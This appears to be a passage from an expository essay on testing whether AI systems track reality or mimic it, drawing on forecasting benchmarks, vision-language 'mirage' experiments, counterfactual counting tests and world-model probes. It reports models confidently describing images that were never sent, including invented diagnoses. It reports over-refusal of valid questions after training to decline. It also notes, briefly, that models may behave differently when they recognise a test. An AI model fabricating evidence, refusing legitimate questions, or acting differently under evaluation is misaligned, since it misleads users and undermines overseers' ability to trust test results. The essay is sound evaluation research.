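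The number of hours is a poor guide to the number of such points. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The hours are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 10 hours would become about 4 or 23. But the doubling rate changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the same analysis.

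These successes support the claim that the model tracks a project's files, its errors and the effects of the model's own changes. They don't meet the conditions of the theorem on long-horizon agents. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes test records less representative of ordinary use.

### Forecasting what nobody has reported yet

A language model's training data end at a date called its training cutoff. When the model answers questions about earlier events, it may be repeating a report from that data. The data contain no reports of later events, and a web search can't find reports of events that haven't happened yet. A record of forecasts therefore deserves more weight than an equally long record of answers about the past.

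The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Epoch AI points out that the outcomes are unknown when the systems answer, so they can't have leaked into the training data. Tests on past events lack this protection. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that narrowly beat the superforecasters' median on two rounds of questions that had already closed. Its developers found possible leaks of later information in 1.65 per cent of its search results. They tested it on only 64 live questions, too few to show whether it was more or less accurate than the market consensus.

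Forecasters usually receive a Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the probability they gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

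AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This means that the data cannot rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it either. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects to this outdated baseline in *Not So Fast*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that the very best human forecasters were still about six months ahead.

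For telling tracking from mimicry, however, superforecasters are the wrong comparison. A forecaster who knows only how often something usually happens can do surprisingly well. Suppose that protests in a country more than double in one month out of ten. Someone who says "10 per cent" every month has an expected score of

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09,

much better than 0.25, and yet this forecaster is doing exactly what the caller with the seasonal average does. A second forecaster follows events in the country and can pick out the fifth of all months in which the chance is really 50 per cent, knowing that in the others it is close to zero. The expected score is then 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. Only the improvement from 0.09 to 0.05 comes from following events.

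This matters for ForecastBench because many of its questions resemble the protest example. Its "dataset" questions are generated automatically from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of political violence. The Forecasting Research Institute itself notes that language models may have an advantage on these questions, since looking up a lot of data and working out base rates (how often events usually happen) helps in answering them. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. Success on these questions shows that a system can find and use the right statistics, which is a real skill, but much of that success may not depend on anything specific to the case.

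ForecastBench also includes questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and these questions often concern one-off events with no obvious base rate. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that in April 2026 superforecasters scored 80.3 on them and the best AI system scored 75.8 (higher is better). By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

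Market questions allow another kind of mimicry, because forecasters receive the current market price, which is already a good estimate of the probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with a forecaster who simply repeats that price. Of the 527 entrants tested by 11 August 2026, 442 did worse than the price. None did better by a margin that survived a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Without the correction, about 26 of 527 tests would pass by luck at the usual 5 per cent level.

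So on these questions, a successful record doesn't yet help us tell whether a system follows events or copies the price. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat the price either, and that isn't a reason to think they ignore the news. The price is much harder to beat than a seasonal average because it reflects what traders know about events. A more revealing analysis would take only the forecasts that differ greatly from both the base rate and the price, and check how often they differed in the right direction.

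### Approval and the gaming problem

An election result shows whether a forecast was right, and a crash shows that a manoeuvre failed, regardless of anyone's opinion. Many chatbot records instead consist of ratings by users or paid reviewers. If these raters can't check the facts, they may approve of a plausible made-up answer as readily as an accurate one.

Approval can even be evidence of mimicry. Suppose the radio station's listeners score the callers on the ten unusual afternoons. Sitting indoors, they approve of the usual answer 80 per cent of the time and of the surprising true answer only 40 per cent of the time. Each approval is then twice as likely for a mimic as for a caller who gives the true answer, so ten approvals favour mimicry by 1,024 to 1.

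Human scoring is more useful when the judges know the subject and have reason to be strict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on the tasks in METR's recent tests that had no automatic check. When models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A record of only automatically checkable tasks would have missed this weakness.

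The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews describe a deeper difficulty they call the gaming problem. Researchers who want to know whether an animal can feel pain look for behavioural markers, such as tending a wound or giving up food to avoid an injury. A crab doesn't learn these behaviours from human writing about pain, but a language model has learned from an enormous amount of such writing and is trained to produce more like it. The model can therefore show the markers of a capacity it lacks. Birch and Andrews are concerned with sentience, but the argument applies equally to markers of tracking, such as a confident tone, abundant visual detail or a remark like "looking more closely".

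Training on human behaviour lowers a marker's likelihood ratio by making the marker more common in systems that lack the capacity. Suppose 90 per cent of animals with some capacity show a marker and only 5 per cent of those without it do. The likelihood ratio is then 18. If training leads 90 per cent of systems without the capacity to show the marker as well, the ratio drops to 1, and a million conversations that contain the marker provide no more evidence than one. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the marker doesn't count against the capacity either. The evidence has to come from behaviour that human writing can't supply, such as the right answer about this afternoon's temperature or about a bug in a program written yesterday.

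### Waiting for unusual cases or setting them up

If one July afternoon in a hundred is unusual, a listener will wait about 32 years for ten of them. A tester who can put both callers in a cold room could get ten unusual cases in a day. Waiting also works only if someone records which afternoons were unusual, and many records of deployed systems give only totals.

Unlike planned tests, a long record includes cases that nobody anticipated. Waymo assesses every new software release against its own safety criteria before using it on the road, yet its cars still mishandled some road closures. A long record is also the only way to estimate how often such cases come up in ordinary use, which matters to anyone deciding whether to ride in the car. But once a weakness has appeared, driving more miles is a slow way to understand it.

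Waymo already uses closed courses, as Paoletto (2026) notes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. On such a course, a tester could close a lane with cones, first with no other hazard nearby and then with one, and leave the closure off every map and list. A car that stops in the first case but drives through in the second can recognise the cones but gives the other hazard priority. A car that drives through both times might not recognise the cones, or might recognise them and ignore them. It would be hard to tell which with any arrangement of cones, but examining the software's internal states might make it easy.

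## Experiments that withhold the image a model is asked about

Researchers can test whether a vision-language model needs a photograph to answer a question about it by asking the question without sending the photograph. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with the leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the answers described the missing image in confident detail.

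### Describing images that nobody sent

The test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, licence plates and circuit diagrams. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent models the questions without the images. They define a mirage as an answer that describes the absent image without expressing uncertainty or treating the image as hypothetical. GPT-5 checked each response for doubt or for a remark that the image was missing, and the mirage rate is the share of responses in which it found neither.

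On average, the models produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers then told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as evaluations commonly do, and most models' mirage rates rose to between 90 and 100 per cent. Without an image, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and the size of a crowd as exactly 98. When asked about an astronomical photograph, one model described Saturn and its rings, another the polar ice cap of Mars, and a third the craters of the Moon.

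Mirages were less common in the companies' ordinary chat interfaces, but they returned when the researchers wrote "Number of attachments: 1" above the question. That line is false, so the prompt is partly responsible for the error. The researchers used a similar line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five types of non-existent medical images, 200 times each. Diseases outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses, so a patient whose photograph failed to upload might be told they have skin cancer.

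Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest that the model fills the gap with the images that usually accompany such a question. In symbols,

P(a | q, no image) = Σ P(a | q, v) · P(v | q),

where a is the answer, q is the question, and the sum runs over possible images v, each weighted by how likely the training data make it for that question. This is the caller who recites the seasonal average. It would also explain the diseases, because people tend to publish scans that show something noteworthy. But the formula is an assumption about what the model does, and nobody has measured these weights inside one.

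### Scoring well without the images

A mirage can also be correct. To find out how often, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding, first with the images and then without. They define

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

One of the tests, MicroVQA, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8 per cent of them (456) correctly without the images and 61.5 per cent with them. Its mirage score, which is its accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them, is 71 per cent. The images added 17.7 percentage points. For every model on every test, the images added less than the model scored without them. Average mirage scores were between 70 and 80 per cent for each model and ranged from 60 to 99 per cent across tests.

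These figures overstate the problem because the score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. MicroVQA questions have up to five options, so random guessing would get at least 20 per cent right. A model that scored 20 per cent without images and 61.5 per cent with them would have a mirage score of about 33. On a test made up of yes/no questions, random guessing would be right half the time, so a model that guessed without the images and scored 75 per cent with them would have a mirage score of 67. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies lowers its MicroVQA score from 71 to 57, which is still high for a model that wasn't given the images. The instructions for the multiple-choice tests also required it to choose an option, so these results, unlike those on Phantom-0, don't show whether it would otherwise have pointed out the missing image.

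In the most extreme case, Asadi and colleagues used a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they tested and beat the average radiologist by more than 10 per cent. It must have relied on regularities in how people and software had written the questions and the options. It also wrote explanations of its answers, some of which were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

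A model with no visual input can still produce a correct answer, a fluent description and a plausible chain of visual reasoning. When a question's wording gives away the answer, such a report has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is almost no evidence that the model used the image.

### Telling the model to guess

Designers of visual tests already knew that some questions can be answered from the text alone. A common way to find these questions is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. When Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 this instruction, its accuracy was lower than without it on all three tests they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

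Asadi and colleagues infer that the model reasons cautiously from the clues in the question when it is told that the image is missing. Otherwise, they infer, it constructs a likely image using hidden patterns learned from similar tests. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the instructions merely named the test, which supports the idea that such patterns matter. However, the request to guess also asked the model to give reasons, and small changes in wording can affect accuracy, so a better control would tell the model that the image is missing and change nothing else. Whatever the cause, asking for guesses misses some of the questions a model can answer without the image.

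### Filtering out guessable questions

B-Clean, the filtering procedure that Asadi and colleagues propose, therefore does not ask models to guess. The tester runs every model in the comparison without images, removes each question that at least one of them answered correctly, and then compares the models with images on the remaining questions. With three models, this removed about three-quarters of each test. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5 per cent on the full MicroVQA test to 15.4 per cent on the 240 remaining questions. On MMMU-Pro, it fell only from 76.0 per cent on the full test to 67.1 per cent on the 428 remaining questions.

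The 15.4 per cent figure for GPT-5.1 does not measure the share of its answers about microscope images that come from looking, because B-Clean removes questions that models answered by luck as well as questions that are guessable. If three models chose at random among five options, at least one would be correct on 49 per cent of questions, and B-Clean would remove all of those. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the rule to five models, it removed 61 per cent of multiple-choice questions, whereas pure guessing would have removed about 70 per cent. It removed only 17.5 per cent of open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

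The filter also discards much of the evidence that the model uses images. GPT-5.1 answered about 185 more MicroVQA questions correctly with the images than without them. About 148 of that gain came from questions that B-Clean removes because at least one model had answered them correctly from the text. GPT-5.1 got 15.4 per cent of the remaining questions right, which is worse than chance and so doesn't show that it uses the images. These may simply be the hardest questions, though, so the score doesn't show that it ignores the images either. The MMMU-Pro result is much more informative. GPT-5.1 got two-thirds of the remaining questions right, while a model that ignored the images would be unlikely to get much more than a quarter, since each question has four options. Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

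### What the image adds

A model that invents an image when it has none may still use one when it is there, and Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim otherwise. Similarly, if somebody steals the caller's thermometer and he goes on reporting 24 degrees as confidently as before, he is now a mimic, but this doesn't show that he ignored the thermometer when he had it.

The gain from adding the image is better evidence, because a model that did not use the image would on average score the same with and without it. Ahmed and colleagues measured this gain for five models on ten kinds of question and found that it varied widely. Average accuracy rose from 12 per cent without the image to 89 per cent with it on questions about scanned documents, and from 9 to 84 per cent on questions about text in photographs. On a set of difficult medical questions, it rose only from 41 to 43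 per cent.

Newer models show a similar mixture. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) compared 28 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 1,116 scientific questions. The models answered 35.5 per cent correctly with the images and 21.0 per cent without them, so the images helped. But when the images were withheld, only 9.2 per cent of responses pointed out that necessary evidence was missing.

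An average gain from including the image doesn't show which answers depended on it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that nobody can tell from the output alone whether a model used an image it was given, which is one reason researchers have tried to detect mirages with probes. The gain doesn't show what in the image made the difference, either. For example, the skin-lesion classifier that had learned to look for rulers would also have done worse without its photographs.

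### Animals with an extra leg

Most dogs in photographs have four legs, so a correct answer of "four" doesn't show whether the model counted them. Asking about a photograph of a five-legged dog is a direct use of the separation test. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made such images by adding a leg to 91 animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo, a star to a flag or a row to a chessboard. They checked every image by hand and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

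The five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, made no mistakes on the unaltered images. Their average accuracy was 17 per cent on the altered images and 2 per cent on the altered images of animals. About 76 per cent of their answers matched the usual count or the familiar answer. Humans with limited time scored between about 45 and 96 per cent, so the task was not always easy for people either. But poor visual perception would produce errors in both directions, and the models' errors were overwhelmingly towards the expected answer. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when the researchers removed the background, which suggests that recognising a familiar scene had triggered the usual answer.

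Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *CounterCount* with easier images and newer models. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels, and kept most of the numbers small. People scored 98.9 per cent on the normal pictures and 97.5 per cent on the altered ones. The average for 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, fell from 91.6 to 49.5 per cent, and in 77 per cent of their errors on the altered pictures the models gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on the normal pictures, 96.9 per cent, but scored only 47.5 per cent on the altered ones.

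The models gave the usual number of parts for about two-thirds of the pictures with a missing part, compared with 22 to 36 per cent of those with an extra part. Replacing the word "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models got the usual number from recognising the parrot in the picture. In such a case the model tracks the species but not the legs, although both are in the same photograph. A warning that some images were altered raised average accuracy on the altered ones to only 53.8 per cent. The main results come from models with their reasoning mode switched off, and switching it on in four open models added about four points.

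When a model gives the wrong number of legs for a five-legged dog, it may have no internal state that follows the number of legs, or it may have one that is overridden by its expectation that dogs have four. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) supports the second explanation, reporting that three models were 15 to 22 percentage points more likely to produce the correct answer at least once in eight attempts than in a single attempt. This is weak evidence, because more attempts also help a model that guesses at random. Vo and colleagues found stronger evidence inside the models, where a probe could recover the number of legs from the image-processing components with 95 per cent accuracy.

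### Which part of the image matters

Models can answer from an image even when it contradicts expectation. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used pictures such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where most people would expect a parrot. They kept only the cases in which a model preferred the expected answer without the image. When they added the image, 11 open models switched to the answer it showed in 64 to 82 per cent of these cases. The question stayed the same, so the switches are direct evidence that the models used the image. The rates are much higher than for counting animals' legs, probably because recognising an eagle is easier.

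A further experiment tested which part of the image the answers depended on. It blurred the whole picture, then restored only the surprising object, which typically covered about a tenth of it. In the nine models tested this way, the share of answers that agreed with the image rose by 10 to 35 percentage points, whereas restoring an equal area elsewhere changed it by between −2 and +6 points. A model that had learned to associate strange answers with strange-looking pictures would not show this difference. The experiment also supports the route test, because it shows that the answer depends on the part of the present input that carries the information.

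Three models from late 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, gave a similar result. When Vankadaru and DuTell cropped the picture to the surprising object, the models still gave the answer that matched the image in 83 to 91 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to 51 per cent for a random crop of the same size.

Another approach is to set tasks whose answers can't be guessed from the wording. *MarrBench* (2026) includes tracing the outlines of objects, and the text of such a task doesn't describe where the edges are. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol all traced the 11 glands in an image of tissue, which a model guessing from the text alone could hardly have done. On a circuit board with two defects, Gemini marked both, while the others missed a thin trace. The tracking has clear limits, since the best system scored 18.8 on a retinal task and a specialised network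 scored 97.5. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) finds that six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, perform well at recognising objects, counting them and reading text in images.

A model that can see an image clearly may still not check its reasoning against it. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) inserted a false claim about the image at the start of a model's reasoning. On 544 questions that all ten models had answered correctly without the insertion, the models' average accuracy fell to 56.5 per cent. A model's written reasoning can therefore diverge from an image even when the model has access to it, and this can lead to a wrong answer.

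### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way training scores a model. Compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores images. The difference in their average training loss, the penalty for assigning a low probability to the right answer, is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer A, given the question Q alone or the question together with the image V. If half of all kitchens contained a kettle, looking at the picture would save one bit per question about kettles. If 98 per cent contained one, it would save at most 0.14 bits. Training then gives the model little reason to look. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in training penalises a confident answer to one.

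Their method, published in October 2026, changes both. The first stage trains the component that connects the vision system to the language model by having it pick the right image for each question out of five. In the second stage, the model receives each of 3,000 questions in four versions: with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same general kind, and an image from a different domain. It has to answer the first and decline the rest.

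They applied this to ten open models, some of them more than once with different random seeds, making 15 configurations in all. On 1,000 new questions, they counted a mirage whenever a model answered as if a black or wrong image supported the question. Before training, the rates ranged from 45.0 to 88.2 per cent. Afterwards they ranged from 2.9 to 18.1 per cent. Human checks suggest that the automatic judge overestimates mirages, so the true rates are probably lower. These are the averages over four training runs of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

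| What the model received | Error | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Image from a different domain | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | False refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row gives the rate of false refusals, which varied from 3.5 to 25.0 per cent between the four runs and was highest in the runs with the fewest mirages. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9 per cent, but the model refused 44.3 per cent of valid questions and its accuracy on them dropped from 52.9 to 35.9 per cent.

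Learning to decline is much easier than learning to interpret images. A model can reject a black image by detecting that it is black, without relating it to the question. Ahmed and colleagues trained one version to decline only black images. It produced no mirages on black images, but answered about 92 per cent of questions about wrong images as if the image were right. Rejecting a street photograph when the question is about a biopsy requires only a rough classification of the picture. A chest X-ray of the wrong patient is harder to reject, and wrong images of this sort accounted for most of the mirages that remained.

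The decision to decline can come from a system separate from the model that answers. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, used a separate image-and-text network to judge whether an image matched the question, and withheld the answer if it did not. Combined with other checks, this reduced mirage rates across 14 models from between 57.3 and 75.0 per cent to about 6 or 7 per cent. The filter did not change the models themselves, so they processed correct images as they had before.

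A model trained to admit that an image is missing can still answer from what is typical when an image is present. Testing for this requires valid images with surprising contents. Ahmed and colleagues ran one relevant test, HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to check whether answers depend on the image. The original model scored 56.2 per cent and the trained one 56.7, a difference well within sampling error.

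## Experiments that test whether learning transfers to new problems

A network that has learned what generates its data should apply that knowledge to questions that were not in its training data, while one that has learned only surface regularities should fail on them. Researchers can test this by teaching the network something new, or by withholding part of the training data and testing the network on that part.

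The standard example comes from astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler discovered that each planet moves in an ellipse, which let him predict where it would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that also explains the tides and the path of a cannonball. Kepler and Newton would predict nearly the same position for Mars next month.

### The inductive bias probe

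*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. A handful of examples always fits many rules, so how a learner generalises from them reveals which cases it treats as alike. The test retrains a network and examines its answers, whereas ordinary probes read a network's activations.

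The tester first chooses a world model, which here means a rule that assigns every input to a state of the world. In one experiment, an input is a list of moves along a row of squares, and the state is the square where the moves end. The procedure then has four steps.

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network, which means training it further, on a few inputs labelled in this way.
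3. Record the copy's answers for other inputs.
4. Start again from the original network with new random labels. Vafa and colleagues used 100 small datasets.

The network can't have learned the labels beforehand, because they are arbitrary. All it can bring from its earlier training is a tendency to group certain inputs together. Two scores measure whether its groups match the true states:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

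D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

Suppose there are only two squares, and every list of moves starts on square 1. Square 1 gets the label 0 and square 2 gets the label 1. The tester teaches two networks the labels for "right" and "right, left". One network generalises by position, and the other by the number of moves.

| Moves | Final square | Answer by position | Answer by number of moves |
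| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | 2 | 1 (taught) | 1 (taught) |
| stay, right | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| stay | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right, left | 1 | 0 (taught) | 0 (taught) |

Over all four ways of labelling two squares, the first network always gives the same answer for lists that end on the same square, so its R-IB is 1. For lists that end on different squares, its answers agree only when both squares have the same label, which is half the time. Its D-IB is therefore 0.5, which counts as perfect with random labels. The network that counts moves has an R-IB of 0.5 and a D-IB of 0.25. A network that gave the same answer to everything would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, so the method needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

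### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A high R² is easier to get because planets move little in a week, but repeating the last position still gave a squared error about 6,000 times larger than the network's.

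In Newton's theory, the state of such a system consists of the masses of the bodies and their relative positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of this state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

They then asked it about the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

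F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, the network predicted the other forces poorly. In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, a program searched for the formula that best described the network's force predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), according to which distance makes no difference to gravity.

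A learner that had the right state could do the task. Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that looks up the two most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples.

They conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for this conclusion than for the failure, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a search might return a different formula each time if the network's predictions followed no simple formula at all.

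Vafa and colleagues also gave three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them. The models had to predict the missing forces, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models' training text contains a great deal of physics. The test was small, covering only five solar systems, and the models weren't fine-tuned for it.

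### Different boards with the same legal moves

The failures were milder on the row of squares. With two squares, all five types of network that Vafa and colleagues tested had high scores, but the scores fell as the row got longer. With five squares, an older design called an LSTM had an R-IB of 0.78 and a D-IB of 0.92, and a transformer had 0.48 and 0.68. Before fine-tuning, every network's most likely next move was legal 100 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that the networks followed the position, because "stay" is legal on every square and a network that always predicted it would do equally well.

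No such trick works in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. Its R-IB was 0.70 and its D-IB was 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a transformer with random starting weights that was fine-tuned on the same small datasets. By this measure, training on 20 million games had not made the transformer any more likely to generalise according to the board.

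Many different Othello boards allow the same next moves, and Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping these boards together. To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind and 0.63 on the second. All five types of network showed this gap, both in Othello and on the row of squares. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to predict the whole board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the predicted board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one.

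Training would encourage this, since it only checks the next move. But a network needs a record of the discs to work out the legal moves turn after turn, and experiments on a similar network have found a representation of the board in its activations that influences its moves. A network may therefore keep track of the board while it plays but not base its generalisations on the board when it learns something new.

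Another result from Vafa and colleagues suggests that the Othello transformer had learned more than its scores indicate. They trained it to answer three new questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. It answered that question correctly 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer never trained on Othello. They report that networks with better scores learned to answer these questions better, but the relationship is weak. Among the trained networks, the simplest recurrent one had the highest D-IB in Othello but did worst on all three questions.

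### Kepler's method and Newton's method

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbital network's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate word. The network starts training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001 and has to learn this from the data, just as a language model has to learn that "couch" and "sofa" are related.

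Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's position from the trained network's vector for that bin, using a linear formula. The R² was only about 0.86. A circular orbit represented by these vectors became four blurred clumps. Gravity depends on distance, which would be hard to calculate from such a poor map.

In a simpler setting, where a point moves back and forth along a line, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D:

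1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V¹·³³ / D¹·¹⁵.

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

A network that takes the coordinates themselves as input doesn't need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors build up because each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which forces the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used continuous coordinates predicted orbits better than networks that used bins, however much data they had.

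The networks still didn't use Newton's method. A network given the last 100 positions encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian world model, because the network seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it.

When the network received only the last two positions, the pattern reversed. It encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The reason is clear from the standard approximation for a moving body:

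next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed. Gravity causes the acceleration. A network given only two positions therefore has to compute the effect of gravity to predict the third, whereas a network given 100 positions can fit a curve.

The network with the longer history also made more accurate predictions, since a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise in any of them. A tester choosing on accuracy would therefore pick the Keplerian network. Both networks have internal states that follow real features of the planet's motion, but their predictions on undisturbed orbits might never reveal which features each one follows. To tell them apart, a tester could simulate a passing star that knocks the planet onto a new orbit. Two positions later, the Newtonian network's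 input would contain all the information it needs, while most of the Keplerian network's input would still describe the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian kind to perform better in situations unlike those in training, but they present this as speculation.

Liu and colleagues also gave their Newtonian network an easier problem than the original one. The central mass and the strength of its gravity were the same in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and the network never had to learn how gravity depends on mass. Because they used ordinary probes, they didn't establish whether the network would apply what it had learned about forces to a new task.

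Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, keeping the 7,000 bins. They fine-tuned several networks on 25 examples of the force per orbit, then compared the predicted force directions with the true ones on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The plain network averaged 0.34. The average was 0.54 for a network that predicted each planet's movement relative to its star and had also learned how its own activations should change as the planet moved. So part of the failure can disappear without changing the bins, although these force results come from a single training run of each network.

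More accurate forecasts weren't always more consistent with the laws of physics. Adding a component that compares pairs of bodies reduced the average squared error in position from 0.20 to 0.06. But angular momentum, which stays constant in a real orbit of this kind, drifted more in the forecasts than before.

The same separation appears in agents that learn a simulator of their surroundings and use it to choose actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three such systems on simple tasks like swinging up a pendulum. Some agents that learned from images earned high rewards although their simulators went wrong within a few steps. For one system, TD-MPC2, the researchers removed the parts that had learned which actions lead to high rewards, so that it had to plan with the simulator alone. Its rewards dropped sharply on the pendulum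 task and on a similar task with a pole on a cart. These results are compatible with the theorem that capable agents contain a world model, because the theorem doesn't require the information to be in the component that engineers call the world model.

### What fine-tuning can damage

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so the test itself might erase the network's encoding of the force. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, report that this happened when they repeated the orbital experiment. They left the network unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the inverse-square force from its activations. The correlation between the probe's estimates and the true values was above 0.90, even for solar systems outside the range of the training data. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05.

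According to Internò and colleagues, the network reduced its errors during fine-tuning by discarding quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relying on constants such as mass. This explanation fits the earlier results well, because three of the five formulas that Vafa and colleagues recovered contain a mass but no distance.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulation of a supernova, Internò and colleagues found that networks had not learned to predict the explosion well, yet a fully fine-tuned network estimated the explosion's energy with an average error of only about 18 per cent, presumably because it had learned to do so during the test.

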